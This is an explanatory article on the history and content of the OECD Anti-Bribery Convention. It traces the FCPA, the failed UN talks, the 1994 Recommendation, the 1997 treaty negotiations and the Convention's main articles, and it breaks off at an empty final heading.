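# The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention and Its Peer Reviews: From Recommendation to Treaty

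## The problem of foreign bribery and the first attempts to stop it

The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention is a treaty under which states promise to make it a crime for their companies and citizens to bribe the officials of other countries. The members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based body of mostly wealthy market economies, signed it in December 1997 with a handful of other states, and it took effect in February 1999. By 2026 it legally bound 46 states, known as its Parties. The treaty contains no penalties for a state that ignores it. Instead, governments examine one another's laws and prosecutions and publish what they find.

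Foreign bribery means offering, promising or giving an undue advantage to another country's official to win or keep international business. The standard case is an aircraft maker that pays a foreign defence minister to choose its planes. The Convention covers only the payer (the supply side) and leaves the official who takes or demands the money (the demand side) to the law of his own country. It can be hard to tell a willing payer from a victim of extortion. In the State Department's *Minutes of Public Meeting of the Working Group* (1977), department lawyer Mark Feldman said that some companies bribed to get what they could not win fairly and some to match a rival's bribe. Still others paid because an official with power over their existing investment demanded it, sometimes as a gift to a party or a charity.

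Lady (2021) argues in *The United States' Global Campaign Against Foreign Bribery* that most foreign bribe money has flowed from multinationals in rich states to officials in poorer ones. Nobody knows the total. Lady cites an OECD estimate that bribes make up 5 to 25 per cent of the value of international business contracts, a wide range that mostly reflects how hard it is to measure secret payments.

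When a company bribes a foreign official, the company gains a contract, the official gains money, and the company's home country gains exports. Honest competitors lose, and much of the cost falls on the public in the official's country, which pays more for its roads or aircraft and may end up with ones it did not need. Brewster (2014), in *The Domestic and International Enforcement of the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, recalls, however, that the political scientist Samuel Huntington thought bribes helped businesses get around inefficient bureaucracies, and that the World Bank once took a similar view of large infrastructure projects. Economists now generally think that corruption slows growth, and that bribes for big procurement contracts do more damage than small payments to hurry a clerk.

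Home governments had little reason to stop foreign bribery, since the harm fell mostly abroad. Brewster argues that corruption at home damages the home economy, so Western governments came under domestic pressure to outlaw it, whereas bribery abroad did them little direct harm and could bring in orders. Embassy staff sometimes helped with the bribery. A number of European countries let companies deduct foreign bribes from their taxable income as a business expense. At a tax rate of 40 per cent, for example, deducting a bribe of 100 saves the company 40 in tax, so the treasury in effect pays 40 per cent of the bribe. Rubin (1982), in *International Aspects of the Control of Illicit Payments*, found it hard to understand how a country could have a meaningful law against bribery while allowing a tax deduction for it.

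### A two-country example

Suppose companies from two exporting countries, A and B, compete for government contracts in the rest of the world. The contracts bring in a total profit of $100 million a year before bribes (all numbers here are invented). If companies from both countries bribe, or companies from neither do, each country wins half the profit. If only one country's companies bribe, they win $80 million and the other country's companies win $20 million. Bribing costs a country's companies $20 million a year. Each government decides whether to police its own exporters, and companies bribe unless their government polices them.

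| Invented profits, in millions of dollars a year | B polices | B does not police |
|---|---|---|
| **A polices** | A 50, B 50 | A 20, B 60 |
| **A does not police** | A 60, B 20 | A 30, B 30 |

If B polices its exporters, A gets 50 by policing its own and 60 by not policing them. If B does not police, A gets 20 by policing and 30 by not policing. Whatever B does, A gets 10 more by not policing, and the same is true for B. So neither polices and each gets 30, although both could have had 50. The companies have spent 40 between them on bribes that cancelled each other out. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Brewster, following the legal scholar Daniel Tarullo, uses it to explain why governments found it so hard to agree on a ban.

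The example assumes that each government cares only about its own exporters' profits, not about the people who live under the bribed official. It also assumes that policing costs nothing and works perfectly, that there is no third exporter, and that the two governments choose once and cannot hold each other to a promise. Its last assumption, that the two countries' companies are equally good, matters more than it may seem. Tarullo quotes a politician who argued that his country's firms needed bribes to compete with more efficient American ones. If A's companies would win only 25 in honest competition, A prefers the corrupt outcome, which is worth 30 to it. A ban would then not benefit both countries, and A will agree to one only if someone pays or pressures it.

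In theory, repetition makes cooperation easier to sustain. Suppose both countries police bribery, and each says it will stop for good if the other cheats. A country that cheats gains 10 in the first year (60 instead of 50) and loses 20 in every year after that (30 instead of 50). Cheating is then worthwhile only for a government that values next year's money at less than a third of this year's. But the threat works only if each country can see what the other is doing, and bribes are secret. The threat also gets weaker as the number of exporting countries grows. If one country in thirty cheats and another goes back to bribery in revenge, this hurts the 28 honest ones as well. Brewster adds that when a foreign market becomes cleaner, every exporter can benefit, including those that did nothing to clean it up. Members of an anti-bribery agreement therefore cannot exclude a cheat from its benefits,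 whereas members of a trade agreement can do so by raising their tariffs again.

Publicity can change these numbers. Suppose a government whose companies are caught bribing suffers embarrassment worth 15, through angry voters and lost standing with its allies. Not policing now yields 45 instead of 60 when the other side polices, and 15 instead of 30 when it does not, so policing is better in both cases. Embarrassment worth only 5 would not change the government's choice, because the gain from not policing was 10. Publicity therefore works only if governments mind it enough, and how much they mind probably varies with the government and the size of the contract.

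If A polices regardless of what B does, B takes 60 and A is left with 20. A then has a strong motive to convert B, even though its policy looks foolish, because A would gain 30 if B began to police and B would lose only 10. A could offer B something in return and still come out ahead, or put pressure on B until it agrees.

### Watergate and the American ban

The United States put itself in A's position in 1977, more or less as a by-product of a domestic scandal. In 1973 the special prosecutor in the Watergate affair, which brought down President Nixon, uncovered illegal political donations by American corporations. *Implementing Global Anti-Bribery Norms* (Spahn, 2012) recounts that Stanley Sporkin, head of enforcement at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, wondered how the companies had recorded those donations in their books. They had falsified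 them. The SEC's *Questionable and Illegal Corporate Payments and Practices* (1976) describes secret "slush funds" outside the normal accounts, some of which companies had also used to pay foreign officials. The SEC alleged that one such fund, at the General Tire and Rubber Company, held as much as $3.9 million; the company settled without admitting or denying the allegation.

The SEC soon suspected more cases than it could pursue individually, so it invited companies to come forward. A company that did so had to appoint people uninvolved in the payments to investigate the past five years, let SEC staff see the results, and report the material facts in a public filing. The company got no immunity, but the SEC was less likely to take action against it. More than 450 companies eventually admitted questionable or illegal payments totaling over $300 million, according to *Impact of Foreign Corrupt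 Practices Act on U.S. Business* (1981), a study by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Spahn notes that these companies included 117 of the 500 largest American industrial firms.

President Ford's administration wanted to make companies disclose such payments but not to ban them, because it thought a ban on conduct abroad would be almost impossible to enforce. The Carter administration preferred a ban. Congress passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) in December 1977 without a dissenting vote, since, as Rubin remarks, "one cannot vote against virtue". It was the first law to make foreign bribery a crime. It also required companies with listed securities to keep accurate books and adequate internal controls, so that slush funds would be harder to hide. Congress regarded the bribes as unethical, bad for foreign relations and unnecessary for doing business.

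Many companies disagreed with that last judgement. GAO surveyed a random sample of 250 large industrial firms, and more than 30 per cent of the respondents with foreign business said they had lost some of it because of the FCPA. Among the bigger firms, the share was about 42 per cent. In a separate survey of leading aircraft and construction companies, just over half of the 28 respondents reported harm. Some said foreign agents and buyers no longer wanted to deal with them.

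There are reasons to discount these claims, which come from companies with an interest in weakening the law. Most respondents reported little or no effect, and American exports had risen since 1977, though a Commerce Department official attributed the rise to a weaker dollar and thought it would have been larger without the FCPA. When the SEC asked the public for evidence of harm in 1980, it received 14 replies. The economics paper *Forbidden Payment* provides better evidence because it did not rely on asking companies. It used four indicators of American business activity in countries where bribery was common, and all four fell sharply after 1977. *Forbidden Payment* concludes that the United States had weakened its own firms without making bribery much less important. This roughly matches the invented table's prediction for a country that polices bribery alone, so the companies' complaint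 probably had some merit, at least in industries that sell to governments.

Leading American companies responded by asking that their competitors face the same rules. In 1988 Congress told the president to seek an agreement in the OECD, after the United States had failed to get one elsewhere.

### The talks in the United Nations

The United States began looking for partners before the FCPA existed. In December 1975 the UN General Assembly condemned corrupt practices by multinational companies and asked governments to prevent them. Three months later, at a meeting in Lima of the UN Commission on Transnational Corporations, the US representative, Rubin, had instructions to propose an international agreement at four o'clock on a Friday afternoon. He did, and met "deafening silence". American negotiators also raised bribery as a distortion of trade under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade,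 the main trade treaty of the time, and met polite silence. The International Chamber of Commerce had been drafting a code, but the effort collapsed once its members seriously examined the procedures for applying it.

The UN set up a working group in August 1976. At first the Americans had in mind a treaty on disclosure, and the State Department's business advisers warned in January 1977 against asking governments to criminalise bribes that their companies paid abroad. By May 1979, however, UN negotiators had a nearly complete draft that included this requirement. Under its eleven articles, states would have punished both the payer and the official, made companies record their payments to middlemen, and helped one another with investigations and extradition. Every two years, each government would have reported on its own performance to the UN Secretary-General, who would have circulated a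 summary, but nobody would have checked the reports.

The draft never reached a diplomatic conference. Developing countries wanted a general code of conduct for multinationals and, ultimately, a large transfer of resources from rich countries to poor ones. According to Rubin, they treated the American wish for a bribery agreement as a bargaining chip. Records from 1980 support his account. A draft decision that United Nations documents attribute to members of the Group of 77, the developing countries' caucus, would have delayed any conference on bribery until the code was complete. In July the United States submitted its own resolution, *International agreement on illicit payments* (1980), and one of the texts that went on to the General Assembly called for a conference by the end of June 1981. In December the Assembly agreed not to make a decision. The United Nations' *Report of the Commission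 on Transnational Corporations on its Seventeenth Session* (1991) shows that the code was still a draft eleven years later.

Rubin complained most sharply about America's Western European allies, who usually sided with it on such matters but here caused "the greatest difficulties". His is the account of a frustrated American delegate, and France did submit its own draft convention. Still, European reluctance is what one would expect from B in the example, which already has its 60. The American position was also a little awkward, because Washington wanted binding rules on bribery while insisting that every other code for multinationals stay voluntary. Rubin concluded that anyone serious about an agreement should base it on trade policy rather than morality.

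### Recommendations, treaties and peer review

The OECD was a suitable place to follow that advice. Its two dozen or so members in the 1970s included most of the big industrialised exporters and few of the governments whose officials took the bribes. They could discuss fair competition among exporters without first settling what rich countries owed to poor ones. However, exporters outside the OECD could carry on bribing.

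The OECD had already touched on bribery once, in its 1976 guidelines for multinational companies. It told companies not to pay or offer bribes, but the guidelines were voluntary and the OECD said explicitly that it would not judge individual cases. Governments can make a firmer commitment through an OECD recommendation or a treaty. The OECD's Council, where every member has a seat, adopts recommendations. They are not legally binding, though members expect one another to follow them, and they usually need no vote in a national parliament, so governments can adopt them quickly. A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, often after their parliaments approve, and a state that then fails to keep its commitments breaks international law. This makes a treaty slower to conclude and more embarrassing to ignore. A treaty does not by itself bring any penalty, and in the example, signing one would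 not by itself change any of the numbers in the table.

OECD members have long used peer review to check whether they keep their promises to one another, in areas such as economic policy and development aid. Officials from some member states examine how another has performed against a standard they have all accepted. They typically send written questions, talk to people in the country, and draft a report, which a committee of all the members then discusses with the government under review. The report makes recommendations, and the committee later asks what the government did about them. The reviewers are not judges and cannot impose fines.

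Peer reviews are useful against foreign bribery because they can show governments whether their competitors are really enforcing the rules, which governments need to know if repeated interaction is to help. Published reports also add some embarrassment for governments that are not enforcing them. Brewster observes that anyone can read a statute, but it is much less clear how to judge whether a government is making a serious effort to enforce it. A country may have no prosecutions because its exporters are honest or because its prosecutors are inactive. Reviewers have a better chance of finding out which if they can question the prosecutors and ask what became of particular allegations.

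## How the 1994 Recommendation became the 1997 Convention

In 1989, a year after Congress told the president to seek an agreement in the OECD, the United States formally asked the organisation to start work on one. The OECD's investment committee set up an Ad Hoc Group on Illicit Payments. The Swiss law professor Mark Pieth chaired the group for most of what followed and later wrote the historical chapter of *The OECD Convention on Bribery*, by Pieth, Low and Bonucci (2014). He knew the talks from the inside but has some reason to think well of them, so it helps that readers can check his account against the surviving dated texts.

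For several years the group achieved little. Governments, including the US government, sent fairly junior officials. The OECD's Council gave the group one cautious mandate at a time, first to compare members' laws and then to study what might be feasible. No campaigning organisation took part, and companies were mostly uninterested. In October 1991 the OECD secretariat asked in a note whether the controversy would shrink as the group moved away from legally binding instruments. The members seem to have thought it would, since they settled on a recommendation in 1993.

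By then the American government had changed. Pieth and colleagues think the first President Bush would probably have accepted a refusal from competitors such as Japan, if only as a reason to weaken the FCPA or abolish it. Bill Clinton's secretary of state, Warren Christopher, had helped draft the FCPA under Carter, and from 1993 he pushed much harder for an OECD text. Prosecutions of Goodyear, General Electric and Lockheed between 1989 and 1995 also convinced American companies that the FCPA would remain in force, so their best hope was a similar law for their competitors.

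### The Recommendation of 27 May 1994

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Bribery in International Business Transactions* (1994) opens with a fairly firm request that members "take effective measures" against foreign bribery. It then asks each country to examine its laws and take "concrete and meaningful steps", but lists only what these steps "may include". The list starts with criminal law, followed by civil and commercial law, tax rules, company accounts, bank records, and the power to deny subsidies and public contracts to companies that bribe.

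A government could therefore tighten its bookkeeping rules, leave its criminal law alone, and reasonably claim to have followed the Recommendation. Each step also had to conform to the country's "jurisdictional and other basic legal principles", which gave an excuse to any government that did not normally prosecute conduct abroad. The definition of bribery was also narrow, covering only advantages given in violation of the official's legal duties, so a company could argue that the official had broken no duty. An American draft of December 1993 had included candidates and party officials in the definition, but the adopted text moved them to a footnote, which notes that some countries define bribery this way.

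The Council addressed the Recommendation's firmest instructions, which come at the end, to its own investment committee rather than to governments. It instructed the committee to monitor what members did and invited it to establish a Working Group on Bribery, which would regularly review each member's steps and examine the tax treatment of bribes. The committee also had to review the Recommendation within three years.

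These provisions turned out to matter more than the list of steps. The ad hoc group now had a permanent successor with continuing duties. Because the OECD works by consensus, a reluctant member can usually prevent changes to a settled text, but the members had agreed in advance to reopen this one by 27 May 1997. The Council adopted the replacement on 23 May 1997. Sceptical governments probably accepted the review because the rest of the text committed them to so little.

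### Taxes first, then criminal law

The Working Group compared members' laws again in 1995 and decided that criminal law had to come first, because the other measures depended on a clear line between permitted and forbidden payments. A tax inspector, for example, cannot easily refuse a deduction for a payment that no law forbids.

The OECD Council acted on tax before it acted on criminal law. On 11 April 1996 it recommended that members which still allowed companies to deduct foreign bribes "re-examine such treatment with the intention of denying this deductibility". This did not oblige members to repeal the deduction, but unlike the 1994 text it specified the result they should aim for. In May 1996 ministers promised to criminalise foreign bribery "in an effective and co-ordinated manner" and asked the Working Group which international instrument would suit the purpose.

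The table follows three subjects through the successive texts, ending with two OECD texts from 1997, the *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Combating Bribery in International Business Transactions* and the *Convention on Combating Bribery of Foreign Public Officials in International Business Transactions*.

| Text | Criminal law | Tax deductions for bribes | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation, May 1994 | Steps "may include" it | Examine them | Regular reviews |
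| Tax recommendation and ministers' promise, April and May 1996 | Ministers commit to criminalise | Re-examine them, intending to deny them | No change |
| Revised Recommendation, May 1997 | Members "should criminalise", with bills by April 1998 | Carry out the 1996 text promptly | Questionnaires, and an examination of each country by the others |
| Convention, December 1997 | Each Party "shall" make it a crime | No provision | Parties "shall" co-operate in systematic follow-up |

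The promise on tax never became part of the Convention. The Convention's binding rules cover only criminal law and closely related matters such as false accounts and legal assistance. The Revised Recommendation stayed in force to cover the rest.

### The dispute over a treaty

By the middle of 1996, governments had agreed to criminalise foreign bribery. They spent the next year arguing about how to make that commitment binding.

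France and Germany led the countries that wanted a treaty. Germany proposed negotiating it in the United Nations, and France in the World Trade Organization (WTO). Their draft relied heavily on anti-corruption texts that European governments had recently agreed among themselves. The United States and others wanted to continue the Working Group's original approach, in which governments would agree on the elements of the crime and each would then put them into its own law. Pieth and colleagues call this approach "collective unilateralism".

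Those who preferred national laws thought a treaty would take too long and might never be agreed. *OECD Anti-Corruption Convention leaves critical questions still open* (1997), a press briefing by Transparency International, a Berlin-based anti-corruption organisation founded in 1993, sets out the case for recommendations. They can spare governments the slow work of drafting a text to fit many different legal systems, and they leave each country free to decide how to act. Supporters of a treaty replied that criminal law needed a firmer commitment. A government that asks its parliament to threaten its own exporters with prison will want to know that competing governments are doing the same. In the two-country example, a country fared worst when it policed alone.

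Each side had reasons to distrust the other. According to Transparency International, the talks began "in a mist of distrust" because some participants thought the treaty's supporters wanted years of drafting during which nobody would have to act. In early May 1997 American officials were openly complaining that France and Germany were blocking a ban. A suggestion to return to the UN made matters worse, because the last attempt there had ended without even a conference and going back was bound to look like a way of dropping the subject. There is less evidence of what the treaty's supporters suspected, but their insistence on a binding text implies that they did not trust others to keep a voluntary promise. This was a reasonable worry after two decades in which America's competitors had declined to follow its example.

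The dates on which national laws took effect, which Pieth and colleagues list, give some idea of which governments were sincere. Germany ratified the Convention on 10 November 1998, four weeks before the United States, so the charge of delay does not fit it well. The German, Japanese and Korean laws came into force on 15 February 1999, the same day as the Convention, and Canada's came into force the day before. These governments were apparently willing to police their exporters but not to go first, so the argument for a treaty was probably more than a delaying tactic. The evidence of France's sincerity is weaker, since it ratified only in July 2000, more than two and a half years after signing the treaty it had called for.

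The Council's compromise in May 1997 gave each camp what it had asked for and set deadlines for both. It recommended that members submit bills criminalising foreign bribery to their legislatures by 1 April 1998 and seek to enact them by the end of that year. It also decided to open treaty negotiations promptly, with a text ready for signature by the end of 1997 and in force twelve months later. Because a Council decision binds members and a recommendation does not, members were now obliged to negotiate a treaty on criminalisation but not yet to pass the bills.

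The two halves also guarded against the failures that each camp feared. The deadline for national laws applied whether or not a treaty existed, so a government could not delay legislation by dragging out the talks without breaking a public promise. The treaty had to conform to "agreed common elements", a two-page description of the crime annexed to the Revised Recommendation, so nobody could restart the drafting from scratch. In its statement at the time, *OECD : Important Milestone in Curbing International Bribery*, Transparency International was also pleased that the promise to end tax deductions did not depend on the treaty, since governments had no reason to wait for one before changing a tax rule.

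### Drafting the Convention

Concluding a treaty among some thirty countries in seven months was an ambitious goal. During the summer, France, Germany, Italy, the United States and the OECD secretariat contributed to a first draft. An informal group of the chairman's "friends" refined it in Lugano, Switzerland, in August, and formal negotiating conferences followed in October and November.

*The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention 1997-2017*, by the political scientist Mathis Lohaus, summarises a more dramatic account that Pieth himself gave at an anniversary event in December 2017. Pieth said that in the mid-1990s he had not believed a binding treaty was possible, because the governments were so far apart. By his account, once a treaty suddenly came within reach, the drafters wrote it over one weekend in a boat house in Lugano.

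His published history suggests that the weekend was one stage of several. The drafting could go so fast because the annex of May 1997 already contained much of the treaty. For instance, the annex stated that considerations of national economic interest "should not" influence prosecutors, and Article 5 of the Convention contains almost the same sentence with "shall not". Governments had already accepted this language, so the drafters' main job was to make it binding.

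Before the last meeting opened on 18 November, Transparency International listed a few hard questions that remained. Negotiators had to decide whether the ban covered bribes to managers of state-owned companies, or to political parties and their officials. They also had to settle how countries such as Japan and Germany, where only individuals could commit crimes, would punish a company, and how many countries had to ratify the treaty before it took effect. The Los Angeles Times' *29 Countries Commit to Pact Against Bribery* reported that the negotiators finished at the last minute on Thursday 20 November. They adopted the text the next day, almost exactly six months after the Revised Recommendation, and 33 states signed it in Paris on 17 December.

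### The entry-into-force rule

Most treaties take effect once a certain number of states have ratified them. Transparency International pointed out that this number is hard to choose for a treaty on foreign bribery. A few slow parliaments can hold up everyone else if it is too high, but governments may put off ratifying if it is too low, for fear of binding their own exporters while large competitors remain free. Requiring every member of the G7, the group of the largest rich economies, to ratify would have given each of them a veto. Transparency International suggested requiring about seven ratifications, perhaps including three or four from the G7.

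The negotiators counted exports as well as countries. Under Article 15 of the OECD Convention, the treaty would take effect on the sixtieth day after it met two conditions. Five of the ten largest exporters had to have ratified it, and those countries had to account for at least 60 per cent of the ten's combined exports. An annex lists the export figures, which add up to $1,459.1 billion for the ten, so ratifying countries needed exports of about $875.5 billion between them. (The list treats Belgium and Luxembourg as one country, because they published joint trade statistics.)

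The five countries that met the conditions ratified within about nine weeks of one another:

| Country | Date of ratification | Exports in the annex ($ billion) | Running share of the ten's exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 13 October 1998 | 212.7 | 14.6% |
| Germany | 10 November 1998 | 254.7 | 32.0% |
| United States | 8 December 1998 | 287.1 | 51.7% |
| United Kingdom | 14 December 1998 | 121.3 | 60.02% |
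| Canada | 17 December 1998 | 91.2 | 66.3% |

Britain's ratification brought the total above 60 per cent by less than $300 million of exports, but only four countries had then ratified and the treaty needed five. Canada ratified three days later, exactly a year after the signing ceremony, and the treaty entered into force on the sixtieth day after that, 15 February 1999. Transparency International's formula would have given nearly the same result. By 14 December seven states had ratified, four of them from the G7.

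The rule gave no single country a veto. If the United States had stayed out, the next five exporters (Germany, Japan, France, the United Kingdom and Italy) would have had 57.5 per cent between them, so one more country would have been enough. If Germany had stayed out as well, the remaining eight would have had 62.9 per cent, so all of them would have had to ratify. Without Japan too, the others could have reached only 48.3 per cent, so the three largest exporters together could have blocked the treaty. Even then, Article 15 allowed any two states that had ratified to declare the Convention in force between themselves after the end of 1998.

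This design was clever because a government worried about going first could ratify early without being bound by the treaty until competitors with a large share of world trade had joined. That removed one reason for not joining, though governments could still be tempted to cheat afterwards.

But the rule had a weakness, because it counted a country's ratification even if the country had no working law. Britain supplied 8.3 of the necessary 60 points, yet Pieth and colleagues date its implementing legislation to February 2002. Without Britain, the Convention would have taken effect after Korea's ratification on 4 January 1999. That would have moved the start date to 5 March, a delay of only 18 days. It mattered more that for three years Britain was bound by the treaty but had no new law to apply it to British companies.

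Governments were worse at meeting the deadlines for national laws than those for the treaty. Even the United States, which already had the FCPA, submitted the Convention to the Senate on 4 May 1998, a month after the deadline for sending bills to legislatures, according to a Senate report. According to the dates given by Pieth and colleagues, only four of the 29 OECD members (Austria, Greece, Iceland and the United States) had implementing laws in force by the end of 1998. A year later 16 did, and Turkey was the last, in January 2003. Some parliaments may have passed their laws on time and delayed their effect, so these figures may somewhat overstate how late governments were. Four years was still fast compared with the two decades after 1977.

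### Why the WTO did not act

The WTO would seem the natural place for an agreement about unfair competition between exporters. Unlike the OECD, it can eventually allow a member that wins a dispute to raise tariffs against the country that broke the rules. The United States had considered using the WTO's predecessor, the GATT, before it went to the OECD in 1989, and France still wanted to use the trade system in 1997.

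In *Rule-Making in the WTO* (2001), the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott attributes much of the WTO's inaction to the political incentives of the main governments, but he adds that the organisation's structure, its approach to law and its way of negotiating also played significant roles. Its size could have been one obstacle, since it had well over a hundred members, including many whose officials took the bribes, and it too decided by consensus. Enforceable penalties made the WTO attractive in theory, but they would also have made an agreement there harder to reach, because governments are more careful about signing rules that can be enforced. A government unsure whether it could control its own exporters might accept criticism from an OECD committee but not the risk of tariffs.

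The fate of a much milder proposal supports this view. FindLaw's *Bribery in International Business Transactions* describes an American initiative for the WTO's Singapore ministerial meeting that would have made government purchasing more open without banning anything. In May 1997 the OECD asked its members to support the WTO's work on such an agreement. That work had produced no results when Abbott wrote four years later, and an outright ban on bribery would hardly have done better.

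Transparency International thought of another way to discourage states from staying out of the Convention. Developing countries might reserve their large contracts for companies from states that had joined. This would have denied outsiders a benefit, as trade agreements do, but it depended on the governments whose officials were taking the bribes.

### Why governments agreed

American pressure is the obvious explanation, and the dates up to 1994 fit it well. The American request of 1989 started the work, which sped up once the Clinton administration took it over in 1993. Washington also tried to embarrass its competitors. The Commerce Department, drawing on company complaints and intelligence reports, published counts of contracts that foreign companies had supposedly won through bribery: 100 cases worth $45 billion before 1994, and 239 worth $108 billion from 1994 to 1998. Outsiders could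 not check these counts, and companies that lose a contract tend to believe the winner cheated, but the counts kept bribery in the news.

American pressure is only a partial explanation. The United States had also pressed its allies between 1975 and 1980, without success. In 1997 it wanted quick national laws, while the idea of a treaty came from France and Germany. American pressure therefore explains why there was an agreement much better than it explains why the agreement was binding.

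Pieth and colleagues point to the end of the Cold War to explain why European governments were more receptive than they had been in the 1970s. They cite commentators who argue that Italian prosecutors could attack widespread bribery only once the Cold War was over, because until then the country's corrupt political structures had seemed a necessary defence against Soviet influence. Scandals in Germany, France and Belgium also made the public less tolerant. These scandals mostly concerned politicians who took money at home, so their effect on foreign bribery was indirect, but a minister who had just promised to clean up politics could not comfortably defend a tax deduction for bribes to foreign ministers. In the two-country example, the scandals made embarrassment more damaging. They are a plausible reason for the general change of mood in the 1990s, but they do not explain well which countries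 acted first, since Italy ratified only in December 2000 and France and Belgium were not early either.

Transparency International took up the OECD's work only after the 1994 Recommendation was adopted, so it and its business allies cannot have brought the Recommendation about. From 1995 the Working Group met regularly with campaigners, companies and trade unions. Before the Council's decision in May 1997, Transparency International drafted an open letter calling for criminal laws against foreign bribery and an end to tax deductions for bribes, and persuaded a number of European business leaders to sign it. Pieth thinks the letter was instrumental in the final stage. He may well be right, because it undermined the assumption that exporters wanted to keep bribing. The companies also had a financial reason to sign, since in the two-country example both countries' exporters earn more under a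 common ban.

Abbott and Snidal (2002), in *Values and Interests*, try to combine these explanations. They distinguish actors who want a rule because they think it right from actors who want it because it benefits them. The two kinds reason differently and use different strategies, and Abbott and Snidal argue that only both together can explain the turning points on the way to the Convention. The 1997 letter illustrates this well, since campaigners who objected to corruption joined with companies that wanted fair competition. The years before 1994 fit the theory less well, because hardly any campaigners were involved. In a footnote, Pieth lists their article among American accounts that he considers incorrect about this period. He blames the errors on documents that are hard to obtain, but does not explain what the errors are. The theory is also difficult to test. Christopher's actions would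 have looked much the same whether he pushed for an agreement because he believed in the FCPA or because American exporters were losing orders.

None of these explanations accounts for how quickly the Convention was concluded in 1997. The Working Group deserves much of the credit. Pieth, who chaired it, takes this view himself, and the documents support him. The group had spent years on definitions, jurisdiction and penalties while most governments still doubted that the work would produce results. When France and Germany asked for a treaty, perhaps expecting a long negotiation, the group already had most of the text. Pieth also credits intense pressure from several governments, and thinks the outcome was certain once the leading G7 countries had decided to go ahead. Canada, Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States all ratified in 1998, and by then other governments would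 have found it hard to justify letting their exporters continue to bribe.

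## What the Convention and its later recommendations require

The Convention has 17 articles and fills about five pages. Its negotiators also adopted official Commentaries, which explain what they meant by particular phrases. According to Pieth and colleagues, the Commentaries began as footnotes. States never ratified them, but the negotiators adopted them unanimously, by the same procedure as the treaty, so they carry considerable weight in interpreting it.

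### The offence

Article 1 of the OECD Convention requires each Party to make intentional foreign bribery a crime. It covers bribes for any improper advantage in international business, not just for contracts. A company can commit the offence by offering a bribe, even if the official refuses it. The offence also covers bribes paid through a middleman or to someone other than the official, such as a brother.

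Unlike the 1994 Recommendation, Article 1 does not require a breach of the official's duty. It covers any use of the official's position, even outside his area of responsibility. The OECD Commentaries give the example of a senior official who takes a bribe to make another official award a contract. Under the Commentaries, a company is guilty even if it made the best bid, if local people tolerate such payments, or if it could not have won the business otherwise. It has a defence if the written law of the official's country permits or requires the payment.

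The official can come from any foreign country, including one that never joined the Convention. Legislators, judges and the staff of international organisations count. So do managers of state-controlled companies, unless the company operates on normal commercial terms without subsidies or privileges. Political party officials count only where they hold public authority in practice, as in some single-party states, and even then only under some countries' legal principles. In many countries, the offence does not cover payments to candidates who have not yet taken office.

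### Penalties, jurisdiction and evidence

Article 2 extends liability to companies. Article 3 calls for "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties, which is vague, but they must also be comparable to those for bribing the country's own officials, which anyone can check. Individuals must face prison terms long enough to allow extradition. The state must also be able to confiscate the bribe and the profits from it, or impose a financial penalty of similar effect. A fine alone may be too small. For example, a company that pays a $1 million bribe for a contract that earns it $10 million is still $4 million ahead after a $5 million fine.

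The rules on jurisdiction in Article 4 are weaker. Each Party must be able to prosecute bribery that takes place at least partly on its territory. The Commentaries recommend reading this broadly, so a telephone call from head office might be enough. A Party that already prosecutes its citizens for crimes abroad must do the same for foreign bribery, but other Parties do not have to. If several Parties could prosecute a case, they must consult when one of them asks, but the treaty does not specify which of them should prosecute.

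Article 5, the most ambitious, forbids investigators and prosecutors to consider national economic interest, relations with another state, or who the suspect is. It therefore bans the calculation in the two-country example, where each government did better by leaving its own exporters alone. But it also leaves cases subject to each Party's own rules, and the Commentaries protect prosecutors' discretion as long as they use it for professional reasons. A prosecutor who drops a case to save an export order is unlikely to record that reason and can usually cite weak evidence instead. The article also does not mention national security, an omission that became important when Britain stopped investigating the arms company BAE Systems.

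Articles 8 and 9 help prosecutors find evidence. Under Article 8, Parties must prohibit secret accounts, invented expenses and false documents that companies use to pay or hide bribes. A company may pay a bribe abroad, but it usually falsifies its books at home, where prosecutors can reach them, which partly makes up for the weak rules on jurisdiction. Article 9 requires Parties to give each other prompt legal assistance and bars them from refusing it because of bank secrecy. Under Article 10, a Party that refuses to extradite a suspect only because the suspect is its citizen must pass the case to its own prosecutors.

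### Functional equivalence

The Convention's preamble describes equivalence among the Parties' measures as essential, but the Parties had very different legal systems and little time to agree. The negotiators therefore chose functional equivalence, under which each country's law must achieve the same result but need not use the same words or institutions. Pieth and colleagues explain that Pieth suggested the idea, which came from comparative law. Applying it means examining how a whole legal system deals with a bribe, including its informal practices, instead of comparing statutes line by line.

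Article 1 sets a minimum standard, so national law must not make prosecutors prove anything beyond what it requires. A country may still, for example, define bribery as paying an official to break his duty, as long as it assumes that every official has a duty to be impartial and does not make prosecutors prove what the foreign country's law says. Japan put the offence in its law on unfair competition, which the Working Group was willing to accept if ordinary prosecutors and judges, not competition officials, handled the cases.

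Company liability is the clearest example of why the negotiators needed this flexibility. If the treaty had required criminal trials for companies, countries such as Japan and Germany would have had to give up the principle that only individuals can commit crimes, and some would probably have refused to sign. Article 2 therefore requires each Party to make companies liable "in accordance with its legal principles", and Article 3 allows non-criminal penalties where criminal ones are impossible.

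The same flexibility makes it hard to tell whether a country has complied. Suppose a regional sales manager bribes a minister through a local agent, and the directors never ask how he won the order. Country X holds a company liable for what any employee does on its behalf. Country Y holds it liable only for what its directors do. Country Z punishes the company only after a court has convicted the manager, who has fled. All three governments can truthfully report that their law makes companies liable for foreign bribery, but only country X can punish this company. The treaty sets up no court to decide which laws are good enough, so the other Parties have to study them closely and judge for themselves.

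*The Liability of Legal Persons for Foreign Bribery* (Gordon and Hickman, 2016) uses about 200 of the Working Group's reports to compare the rules of the 41 countries that were then Parties. Sixteen of these countries had no established system of company liability before the Convention, except possibly in areas such as tax and customs. Forty of the 41 made or changed relevant law after 1997, and many expressly attributed this to the Convention and to pressure from the Working Group. Twenty-seven countries chose criminal liability and 11 chose another form. At least two, Mexico and the United States, have both.

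Gordon and Hickman, who worked for the OECD, also found that the laws still varied widely. The treaty permits this, so it is not necessarily a failure. More worryingly, the Working Group often could not judge parts of a country's system, because there were no court decisions or because local lawyers disagreed about what the law meant. Some countries were also very slow to change their laws. The OECD (2018) reported that Argentina first made companies criminally liable for corruption in November 2017, more than sixteen years after it ratified the Convention.

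### What the negotiators left out

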